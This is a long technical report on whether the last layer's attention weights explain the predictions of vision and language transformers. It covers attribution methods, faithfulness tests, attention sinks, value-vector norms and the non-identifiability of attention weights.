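# Whether final-layer attention explains a transformer's predictions, and the claim that attention is not class-specific

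## How a transformer classifier reaches a prediction, and what an explanation of it should show

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into a sequence of pieces, such as words or small squares of an image, and builds a description of each piece using information from the others. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one piece draws on another. These weights are easy to extract, and people who want to know why a transformer labelled a photograph "dog", or a film review "negative", often overlay the last layer's weights on the input and read the bright regions as the reasons. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether that reading is justified. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) objects that the picture is the same whichever class one asks about, so a map meant to explain "dog" would be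 identical to the map for "cat". To judge the practice or the objection, one needs to know how the network turns its input into class scores and what an explanation of those scores should show.

### One image through the network

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix turns these values into a vector, which in the Base version of the model also has 768 numbers. The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch vector, because nothing else records where the patch came from.

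The network places one more vector, the classification token ([CLS]), in front of the 196 patch vectors. It corresponds to no part of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image. So 197 vectors enter the first layer, and each of the 12 layers outputs 197 vectors of the same size.

Every layer has two parts, self-attention and a feed-forward network. Self-attention comes from the original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented in *Attention Is All You Need* as a translation system. In ViT-Base it consists of 12 heads, which are separate attention computations that run side by side. Within one head, three learned matrices turn each position's vector into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how well the two match. Stack the queries,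 keys and values of all positions as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, write $d$ for the length of a query (here 64), and the whole head is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

The head compares every query with every key and divides the resulting scores by 8. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into attention weights. It replaces each score $s$ with $e^s$ and divides by the sum of these exponentials across the row, so every weight is positive and each row sums to 1. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

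Suppose there are three positions, and one position's scores for them, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is about (0.76, 0.33). Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Without the division, a typical score with 64 components would be around 8 in size, large enough for softmax to give nearly all the weight to one position and leave almost no gradient for training.

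The layer then joins the 12 heads' outputs, each 64 numbers long, into one vector of 768 numbers and mixes them by multiplying the vector by another learned matrix, the output projection. The layer uses several heads because a single head can produce only one average per position. Twelve layers of 12 heads produce 144 attention matrices, each with 197 × 197 entries, or about 5.6 million weights for a single photograph. Final-layer attention, the map in dispute, keeps only the last layer's weights from [CLS] to the patches and usually averages them over the heads, which leaves 196 numbers.

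The layer does not replace the old vectors with the result of attention. It adds the result to them. This path around the attention step is the skip connection, and it allows information to pass a layer without going through attention at all. The feed-forward part comes next, with a skip connection of its own. It expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks it back to 768. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for all the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the layer as

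$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell,$$

where MSA is the attention of all heads together with the output projection, MLP is the feed-forward part, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention is thus the only step at which anything moves from one position to another, and anything that [CLS] comes to contain about the photograph must have reached it through attention in some layer.

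After the twelfth layer, the network normalises the final [CLS] vector once more and passes it to the classifier. The classifier does not use the 196 final patch vectors. In a ViT fine-tuned for a task, the classifier is a single linear layer with one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. The logit, or raw score, of class $c$ is the dot product of $w_c$ with the final [CLS] vector $y$, plus a constant. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so there are 1,000 logits. Softmax, this time across the classes, turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

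BERT, the language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT*, processes text tokens the way ViT processes image patches. The tokens are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and BERT puts [CLS] in front of them. ViT's Base model took its dimensions from BERT, with 12 layers, 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers. For classification, only the final [CLS] vector goes to a linear layer, which has one row of weights per label. Classifying a film review as positive or negative therefore gives two logits, compared with 1,000 for the photograph. The layers differ slightly, because BERT normalises after each addition and ViT before each part, but the account of heads, values and skip connections applies to both.

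### Attribution maps

This report considers one form of explanation, the attribution map, which scores how much each word or patch mattered to the prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector with one entry per input feature that divides the credit for a single prediction $f(x)$ among the features. In a classifier with several classes, $f$ is the logit of one chosen class, so asking how much a patch mattered requires naming a class, which need not be the one the network predicted. For an image, the 196 patch scores form a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches smoothly over the photograph to make a heat map.

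Many methods compute such maps from a class's logit, and three of them recur in the debate over attention.

A gradient measures how fast the logit changes when an input value changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for all inputs at once by applying the chain rule backward from the output. The measure is local. As Karimi and Rezaeian (2026) note in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, it approximates a non-linear network only close to the given input, and a feature can matter a good deal while its gradient is near zero because the logit has levelled off. A common variant multiplies each gradient by its input value.

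*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method of the same name for convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters over them. The method takes the gradient of a class's logit at the last convolutional layer, uses it to weight that layer's feature maps, and adds them into one coarse map of the regions that matter for the class. A ViT has no such layer, so applying Grad-CAM to it requires a substitute. Chefer and colleagues use the [CLS] row of the last attention layer. The network's final output vectors would not work, because only the [CLS] vector reaches the classifier, so the gradient at every patch vector is zero.

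Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity of relevance and passes it backward, layer by layer, to the input. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the simplest rule, a neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 sends back 4 and 2. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the defining principle as conservation, meaning that the contributions in every layer sum to the logit. The method was originally a tool for finding the pixels behind an image classifier's output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to find out which heads mattered, so it stopped the backward pass at the heads instead of continuing to the words.

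These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where both inputs equal 1 and so the output is 1. The method of integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a chosen starting point to the input. If the starting point is (0, 0), it gives each input half the credit. If the starting point is (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, since only the second has changed. Larger networks allow many more such choices. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A respectable calculation is therefore a weak reason to believe the map it produces, and we need some other standard for judging the map.

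### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that earlier work often conflated, though an explanation can meet either one without the other. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausible and faithful explanations with an invented system that explains a text classifier by highlighting parts of the text. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they make better decisions. On the correct predictions, the explanation is plausible but wholly unfaithful, because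 the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the classifier works. The system would still score well in a study that measured only users' performance. The risk is greater when someone acts on the supposed reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

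They recommend against asking people to rate how faithful an explanation is, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misdescribe it on some inputs, and one counterexample does not make the explanation useless. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

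### How researchers test a map

Perturbation tests are meant to measure faithfulness. They remove parts of the input in order of their scores in the map and record how the prediction changes. Chefer and colleagues run the test on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the positive version, they mask pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and accuracy should drop sharply early on if the network relied on the high-scoring pixels. In the negative version, they start with the lowest scores, and with a good map accuracy should hold up for a long time because the irrelevant pixels are removed first. They score each run by the area under the accuracy curve as masking goes from 10% to 90% of the pixels, so lower is better in the positive test and higher is better in the negative. They run both versions twice, once with the map for the predicted class and once with the map for the labelled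 class.

For text, researchers delete words instead of pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg mention two such measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the output is preserved when only those words remain. All these tests rely on the network's own behaviour rather than human opinion. However, they assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, and they test the network on incomplete inputs of a kind that may not have appeared in its training.

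The other kind of test compares the map with marks that people made. For images, the marks are segmentation masks, which label each pixel as object or background. Chefer and colleagues use 4,276 such images from 445 ImageNet categories and compute three scores. For pixel accuracy, they label every pixel above the map's mean value as object, then count the pixels on which map and mask agree. Mean intersection over union divides the area that map and mask share by the area they cover together. Mean average precision uses the map's graded values, so it needs no cut-off. For text, they use film reviews in which people highlighted the passages that support the verdict. They take a map's top 10 to 80 tokens, in steps of 10, and compute an F1 score, which is high only if most of the chosen tokens are highlighted and most of the highlighted tokens are chosen.

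Agreement with human annotations measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the network uses what a person would use, which is often what we want to find out. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water around them. A map that highlights the water describes the classifier correctly and would do well on a test that masks the highlighted pixels first, but it would score badly against an outline of the hull. A map that highlights the hull would match the outline but do badly on the masking test. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed whether a map should show all the pixels of the object or only the few places that determined the decision, and they report results on both kinds of test.

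## Final-layer attention as an explanation, and the argument for it

Final-layer attention (FinAtt) takes about the least computation of any attribution map for a transformer. It consists of numbers that the network already computes to make its prediction, whereas gradient methods and relevance propagation need a second pass through the network, backward from a chosen logit.

### From attention weights to a heat map

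In the form that Chefer and colleagues describe, with the usual averaging over heads, the procedure for a ViT has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store the last layer's attention matrices, one for each of the 12 heads in ViT-Base.
2. Keep the [CLS] row of each matrix. The other 196 rows update patch vectors that the classifier never uses.
3. Average the 12 rows, entry by entry.
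4. Delete the entry for the weight from [CLS] to itself, which leaves 196 scores.
5. Arrange the scores in a 14 × 14 grid, in the order of the patches.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the nearest patch scores.

Text needs no grid. The scores go straight onto the words, once the entries for BERT's separator tokens are gone too. If the network has $L$ layers and $H$ heads, and $A^{(L,h)}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in the last layer, the score of patch $j$ is

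$$\mathrm{FinAtt}_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(L,h)}_{\mathrm{[CLS]},\,j}.$$

Take an image with four patches and a last layer with two heads, whose [CLS] rows are as follows.

| | [CLS] | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

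Without the [CLS] column, the patch scores are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. In a 2 × 2 grid, the top left is brightest, the top right is darker, and the bottom row is darkest.

The averaged map obscures the difference between the two heads. Head 1 gives half of its weight to patch 1, while head 2 gives that patch only 0.10 and puts more on patch 2. The average gives patch 1 slightly more weight than patch 2, which describes neither head. Averaging also weights the heads equally, although the output projection determines how much each head's result changes the [CLS] vector. If the projection multiplied head 1's numbers by nearly zero, head 2's row would be the better account, and patch 2 should rank first.

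The map also omits [CLS]'s weight of 0.30 on itself. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) colours its attention maps on a scale from zero to the highest value in the map, so only the proportions between patches are visible. Patch scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the same picture as the scores in the example, even though 93% of [CLS]'s weight would then be on itself. Enlarging the grid doesn't add detail either, because a ViT-Base map contains only one number for each square of 16 × 16 pixels, although it may look smooth at the level of pixels.

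### Names and numbering

Chefer and colleagues call this map raw attention. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) and *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) shorten the name to RawAtt, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) calls it Attention-last. The label FinAtt goes back at least to Böhle and colleagues.

The papers also disagree on whom to credit for the map. *XAI for Transformers* cites Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), and *Better Explain Transformers* cites Abnar and Zuidema (2020), who are better known for attention rollout. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability* cites Jain and Wallace, whose 2019 paper is titled *Attention is not Explanation*. Probably nobody invented the map, since anyone who looks at the weights gets it.

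"Raw attention" can also mean the sum of the attention scores of all layers, as in *Attention Guided CAM* (2024), or the attention of the first layer, as in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Hu, Liu and colleagues justify their choice by citing Chefer and colleagues, whose observations they take to show that first-layer attention is more faithful than attention in deeper layers.

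Chefer and colleagues observed the opposite. Their method works backward from the network's output, so they number the blocks (layers) in that direction. The "block 1" from which they take raw attention is therefore the last layer, as they explain in their appendix. They also tried versions of their method that used a single block. On the test against object outlines, the version with the block nearest the output reached a pixel accuracy of 78.32%, compared with 60.30% for a version with a block near the input. The citation most likely resulted from assuming the usual numbering, which reverses these results.

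Hu and colleagues have a second reason for using the first layer, which doesn't depend on the citation. Later layers work on vectors that already mix information from different patches. But [CLS] enters the first layer as the same vector for every image, so its queries are also the same, and it has no information from the image yet that could influence where it attends. Whatever the merits of using the first layer, the scores that Hu and colleagues report for "raw attention" describe a different map from the one Chefer and colleagues tested under that name.

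### Where the practice comes from

People displayed attention weights as explanations before transformers existed. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. For each French word it produced, the network assigned weights to the words of the English sentence. The paper printed these weights as a grid with one row per French word, so anyone who knew both languages could check the alignment by eye. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, except where the two languages order their words differently, as in "European Economic Area" and "zone économique européenne".

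Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to images in *Show, Attend and Tell*. Their network wrote captions for photographs, and for each word they overlaid the network's attention weights on the photograph as a bright patch. For "frisbee", the patch covered the frisbee. They also showed failures, and used the maps to see what the network had mistaken for something else.

Both systems compute new attention weights for every word they produce, so each map belongs to one output. A ViT classifier computes each head's [CLS] row once per image and uses it for all 1,000 logits. People thus carried the habit of reading attention as an explanation from networks that make a map for each output to networks that make one map for each image.

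Maps from a method named DINO did much to make the habit attractive for vision transformers. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained ViTs on photographs without labels. Two copies of a network process different crops of the same photograph, and training pushes the output of one towards the output of the other. When Caron and colleagues plotted the last layer's [CLS] attention weights, the bright regions followed the outlines of objects more cleanly than in ViTs trained with labels. DINO training involves no classes, so there was no prediction of "dog" for the maps to explain. The maps are very persuasive because they look plausible, and they show that the attention of [CLS] can concentrate on objects, but they don't show what a classifier does with that information.

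It is harder to say how common the practice is now. Chefer and colleagues called it common in 2020. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), a later paper from the same group, used the last layer's attention as a baseline for models that combine text and images, such as VisualBERT and LXMERT. In biomedical imaging, Tran et al., who compare explanation methods on pictures of blood cells, write that the focus in practice is on visualising raw attention values. *SkipPLUS* (2024) attributes the use of last-layer weights to "early works" and notes that recent studies have cast doubt on its reliability. Yet *There is More to Attention* (2025), which applies statistical filtering to a ViT's attention, still takes its final explanation from the [CLS] row. Most of these remarks come from people proposing a replacement, who have some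 reason to describe the old method as widespread. They are evidence that the practice persists, but they don't measure how common it is.

### The argument in five premises

Those who defend the map usually do so in a sentence or two. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes attention as a "built-in explanation", provided it is understood as weighing each token's relevance. Hu and colleagues consider ViTs self-explanatory, unlike models that need a separate explanation method after training. Chefer and colleagues reject the map, but they concede that, because attention links every token to [CLS], it is intuitive to treat the strength of each link as the token's contribution to the classification.

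The intuition has some basis, because any information [CLS] contains about a patch must have reached it through attention in some layer. The weights are also the exact ones the network used. They can be read as shares of a whole, and unlike integrated gradients, they don't require the user to choose a baseline.

But several steps lie between "the network used these weights" and "these patches are why it predicted *dog*". Written out, the argument has five premises:

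1. The classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector.
2. [CLS] gets its information about the input in the last layer.
3. An attention weight measures how much [CLS] takes from a position.
4. When the last layer begins, each position still stands for its own patch or word.
5. What [CLS] takes from a position counts in favour of the class one wants to explain.

If all five premises hold, patch 1 in the example, with a score of 0.30, supplied one and a half times as much of the support for "dog" as patch 2, with 0.20. The argument needs every premise. If the vector at patch 1's position had come to describe patch 2, the map would show the score for patch 2's content at patch 1's position. If the value vectors differed greatly in size, a position with a small weight could contribute more than one with a large weight. Chefer and colleagues object to the fifth premise because no step of the procedure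 refers to a class.

If a premise is false, the argument no longer justifies trusting the map without a perturbation test. The map could still be right, since the patches with high weights might be the ones that matter for reasons the argument does not capture, and the test can check whether they are. The first two premises depend on how a model is built, so one can check them against its design.

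### Models without a [CLS] vector

BERT and the original ViT satisfy the first premise by design. Some other transformers have no [CLS] token. All of Böhle and colleagues' models, including the conventional ViTs they trained for comparison, average the final vectors of all positions and classify the average. Swin, one of the three image transformers for which Hu and colleagues report raw attention, does the same.

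In such a model there is no [CLS] row to keep. A little algebra suggests a substitute. If there are $N$ positions, the average of one head's outputs over all of them is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\,v_j \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}\Big)v_j .$$

The bracket on the right is the average of column $j$, which is the mean weight that position $j$ receives from all positions. These column averages weight the positions in the averaged vector, just as the [CLS] row weights them in the [CLS] vector, so one can treat a map of them as the counterpart of FinAtt.

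The repair is incomplete because of the skip connection around the last layer's attention. With averaging, this connection carries every patch vector past attention and into the average, whereas in a ViT with [CLS], the only vector it carries that matters to the classifier is the [CLS] vector. If the last layer's attention returned only zeros, a classifier that uses the average would still receive information from every patch, and no map of that layer's weights would show any of it.

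Still, when Böhle and colleagues ran pixel-masking tests on their conventional ViTs, FinAtt ranked first among the post-hoc methods (those applied to an already trained model). This ranking could mean that the weights track something useful there even though the argument for them fails, or only that the other methods were poor.

### What [CLS] gathers before the last layer

The second premise is false for BERT and ViT, and the open question is how far from true it is. In a ViT, every layer adds to the [CLS] vector twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part. Write $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what the two parts of layer $\ell$ add. After 12 layers the [CLS] vector is

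$$z_{12} = z_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right).$$

The starting vector $z_0$ is the same for every image, so only the other 24 terms depend on the photograph. FinAtt records the attention weights used to compute one of them, $a_{12}$. That term also influences $m_{12}$, because the last feed-forward part takes the result of the last attention step as input. The remaining 22 terms are computed before the last layer.

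Apart from the final normalisation, which rescales the whole vector, a logit is the sum of these terms' contributions. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 10, with 9 coming from earlier layers and 1 from the last. Even a perfect account of the last layer's attention would then explain only a tenth of the score. If [CLS] already contained enough information to identify the dog by layer 8, its last-layer attention could fall on the lawn and the model would still predict "dog".

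Information from earlier layers also enters through the attention step. When [CLS] attends to its own position, the value vector there is computed from what [CLS] collected in those layers. In the four-patch example this share is 0.30, and the procedure removes it from the map. When [CLS] gives a large weight to itself, the second premise may be badly wrong, and a reader who has only the heat map can't see that weight.

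Böhle and colleagues found that the skip connection overwhelmed attention in some B-cos ViTs, transformers in which every component acts as a matrix that depends on the input, so that one matrix can summarise the whole network. In versions with the standard attention module, the vectors from the skip connection were on average several orders of magnitude larger than those from attention, and in one model about 100,000 times larger. They attribute this to the layer normalisation before attention, which removes the scale of the incoming vectors, while the skip connection preserves it. When they moved the normalisation so that it affected only the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors became similar in size, the models classified images more accurately, and the attention maps went from diffuse to clearly structured.

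With a factor of 100,000, the attention layers hardly affect the prediction, so a map of their weights does not explain it. An ordinary ViT would probably not show so large a factor. These were small models on top of a frozen convolutional network, and Böhle and colleagues had multiplied that network's features by 1,000 to help the signal through, which may account for part of the gap. But an ordinary ViT also normalises before attention and leaves the skip connection unnormalised, so its design allows a milder imbalance of the same kind.

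An experiment on ViT-Base is more favorable to the last layer. The full method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines all 12 layers, reached a pixel accuracy of 79.70%, against 78.32% for the version that used the last layer alone. The scores on the two perturbation tests differed by less than two points. If [CLS] had drawn on very different parts of the image in earlier layers, leaving those layers out should have reduced performance more. However, both versions multiply relevance scores by gradients, which FinAtt does not use, and neither measures how much [CLS] received from each layer. The earlier layers may have contributed most of the information and drawn it from much the same patches as the last layer, in which case the last layer's map would look right even though the second premise was false.

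*Going Deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) introduced CaiT, a family of models that nearly satisfies the premise. In CaiT, the patch vectors first pass through a long stack of layers without [CLS]. The network adds [CLS] only for the last two layers, where the patch vectors stay fixed and only [CLS] changes. Before these two layers, [CLS] contains nothing about the photograph, so the skip connection has no earlier information about it to carry. FinAtt shows the attention weights of the second layer, and a similar map of the first would show the rest. The premise would hold exactly if there were one such layer instead of two.

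The fourth premise, however, is harder to defend for CaiT. In a ViT, [CLS] can take in some information in the first layer, where each patch vector still describes only its own patch. In CaiT, [CLS] draws on the patch vectors only after they have exchanged information through two dozen layers or more. The weights show almost completely which positions [CLS] drew on, but the vector at a position may describe much more than the patch highlighted in the attention map.

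## What an attention weight leaves out

The third premise is that a weight measures how much a position contributes to [CLS]. The fourth is that the position still represents its own patch or word. Both are about the vectors that [CLS] attends to, and either can be false even though the weights are exact.

### Weights and value vectors

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and only the product reaches [CLS]. If [CLS] gives a weight of 0.8 to a position whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a position whose value vector has length 2, the first position contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.2. The attention map makes the first position look eight times as important, although the second contributes a vector two and a half times as long.

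Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT. The output projection after a head is linear, so they could apply it to each value vector separately instead of to the weighted average. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ when the layer begins, the head adds

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

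to position $i$. Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is this head's part of the output projection. An attention map shows only $\alpha_{ij}$. Kobayashi and colleagues propose to look at the length of the whole contribution, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

They ran a pre-trained BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ was 22% of its mean. In the head with the widest spread, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Weight and contribution differed most for [CLS], the separator token [SEP], commas, and periods. These tokens receive very large weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019, but they contributed little because their transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP],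 where the short vectors largely cancelled the large weights, and −0.06 for ordinary words.

These errors distort a FinAtt map less than they first appear to. The map for a text usually omits [CLS] and [SEP], so the worst errors would remain only at punctuation marks. Among ordinary words, a spread of 22% can reorder two words with similar weights but will rarely put a word ahead of one with five times its weight.

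In BERT, rarer words tend to have longer vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its vector, but almost none (0.06) between its rarity and its weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words through their vectors, and a map of weights alone will tend to overstate the influence of "the" relative to "tedious". The measurements come from all layers of a model without any fine-tuning for classification, so they don't give the size of the error in the last layer's [CLS] row.

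The same group also tested the idea on a German-to-English translation system. Attention weights had given noisy word alignments in that system, but the lengths of the contributions matched human alignments better.

Length is still an incomplete measure. Two contributions of length 1 that point in opposite directions sum to zero, although each looks important alone. Length also doesn't describe the content of a contribution. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates where a head attends, which depends on the query and key matrices, from what it copies from there, which depends on the value and output matrices. A head could attend almost entirely to a dog's face and copy only the colour of the fur. The map would highlight the face, and people would probably assume that the network had used its shape.

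### Attention sinks

A trained network can give most of a head's weight to a token that contributes almost nothing, probably because softmax forces the weights in a row to sum to 1. When no position is relevant, the head cannot give every position a low weight, but it can get nearly the same effect by putting the weight on a position with a short value vector. Clark and colleagues had proposed that BERT uses [SEP] in this way and called the behaviour a "no-op". Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support this proposal by showing that the large weights on [SEP] move little information.

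Models that generate text behave similarly, usually with the first token. An attention sink is a position that receives large weights regardless of its token's meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the share of heads in which the first token received a mean weight above 0.3 from the positions of a 64-token sequence. The share was 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. With random tokens in place of text, it was still 91% in LLaMA3-8B, so the sink hardly depends on the text's content. The first token's value vectors in that model are much shorter than those of other tokens.

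Gu and colleagues also trained small models, in which sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which doesn't make the weights sum to 1, no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. This is good evidence that the fixed sum is at least part of the cause.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention sinks prevent over-mixing, because a head that puts its weight on the first token adds little from the other tokens to the vectors it updates. The paper found that models trained without a special start-of-text marker still formed a sink at whatever token came first, though it was slightly weaker. When the marker always came first in training, removing it afterwards also removed the sink.

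*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) uses the causal mask to explain why the large weights go to the first token. The mask lets each position in a generating model attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so every position can attend to the first token and no other token can change it. This explanation cannot apply to BERT or ViT, which have no causal mask. In BERT, the large weights go to [CLS], which is the first token, but also to separators and punctuation marks.

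Some newer designs avoid attention sinks. Unnormalised sigmoid attention removes the need for a sink, and a gate that can scale a head's output down to nearly zero should do the same. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, cited in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), describes its design as "attention-sink-free" in its title. The more common remedy is to add a token that serves only as a sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* reports broad agreement that this works in practice, but the large weights remain and simply move to the added token, which has no content of its own.

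Some sinks may also affect the output. *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews research on models that combine images and text, cites a recent analysis reporting that the sink stores global information that affects the output. One therefore cannot delete the largest weight from a map on the assumption that it never matters.

### Different weights with the same output

Short value vectors are a special case of a more general problem. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights, because many different rows of weights would produce exactly the same output.

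If three positions have one-component value vectors of 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give a weighted average of 2. The middle position has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second, but nothing later in the network can differ between the two cases. The two sets differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), and adding such a multiple changes neither the sum of the weights nor the average.

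For ViT-Base, a row has 197 weights, and a value vector has 64 components. A change to the row does not change the output if it satisfies 64 equations, one per component, and one more equation keeps the row's sum at 1. The row can therefore change in at least 197 − 64 − 1 = 132 independent directions without affecting the output. With $d_s$ positions and value vectors of length $d_v$, there are at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ such directions. The new weights must also not be negative, but softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is possible. The step may have to be very small if it lowers a weight already close to zero.

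The result depends on the length of the input. BERT's value vectors also have 64 components, so a review of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 free directions, but the argument guarantees none for a review of 60 tokens. The argument applies to each head separately, and averaging the heads, as FinAtt does, doesn't remove this freedom. If the free directions differ between heads, changing several heads at once can shift the average in directions that no single head allows.

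*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) replied that Brunner and colleagues had considered only how value vectors are averaged, and had ignored the step that produces the weights. Queries and keys restrict which rows of weights a head can compute, and the paper found that the size of the key vectors matters a great deal. In ViT-Base, if one keeps the keys fixed and varies only the query of [CLS], there are 64 numbers to choose and 64 output components to match, so counting equations no longer guarantees that different weights could give the same output. The proof therefore shows that other weights would have had the same effect, but not that the network could have produced them. One of the disputes that began in 2019 was whether such alternatives count against an explanation.

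Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They split each row into a component that the value vectors cancel and a component at right angles to it, and they named the second effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it. A singular value decomposition of the value matrix $V$ gives a set of perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that span all the rows with $xV = 0$. For a row $a$ of attention weights, effective attention is

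$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle a, u_j \rangle\, u_j .$$

In the three-position example, both rows have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The third position ranks highest because its value vector is the longest. These weights don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they aren't shares of a whole. A position whose value vector is zero always gets an effective weight of zero, so effective attention and the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues should agree on some tokens.

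Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT-base on five text tasks and compared the two kinds of weights. They used a classifier to sort attention matrices into visual patterns, including vertical stripes, which appear when most positions attend to the same separator. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, vertical stripes fell from 27.9% of matrices to 11.5%. Blocks, in which words attend to other words in the same sentence, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%.

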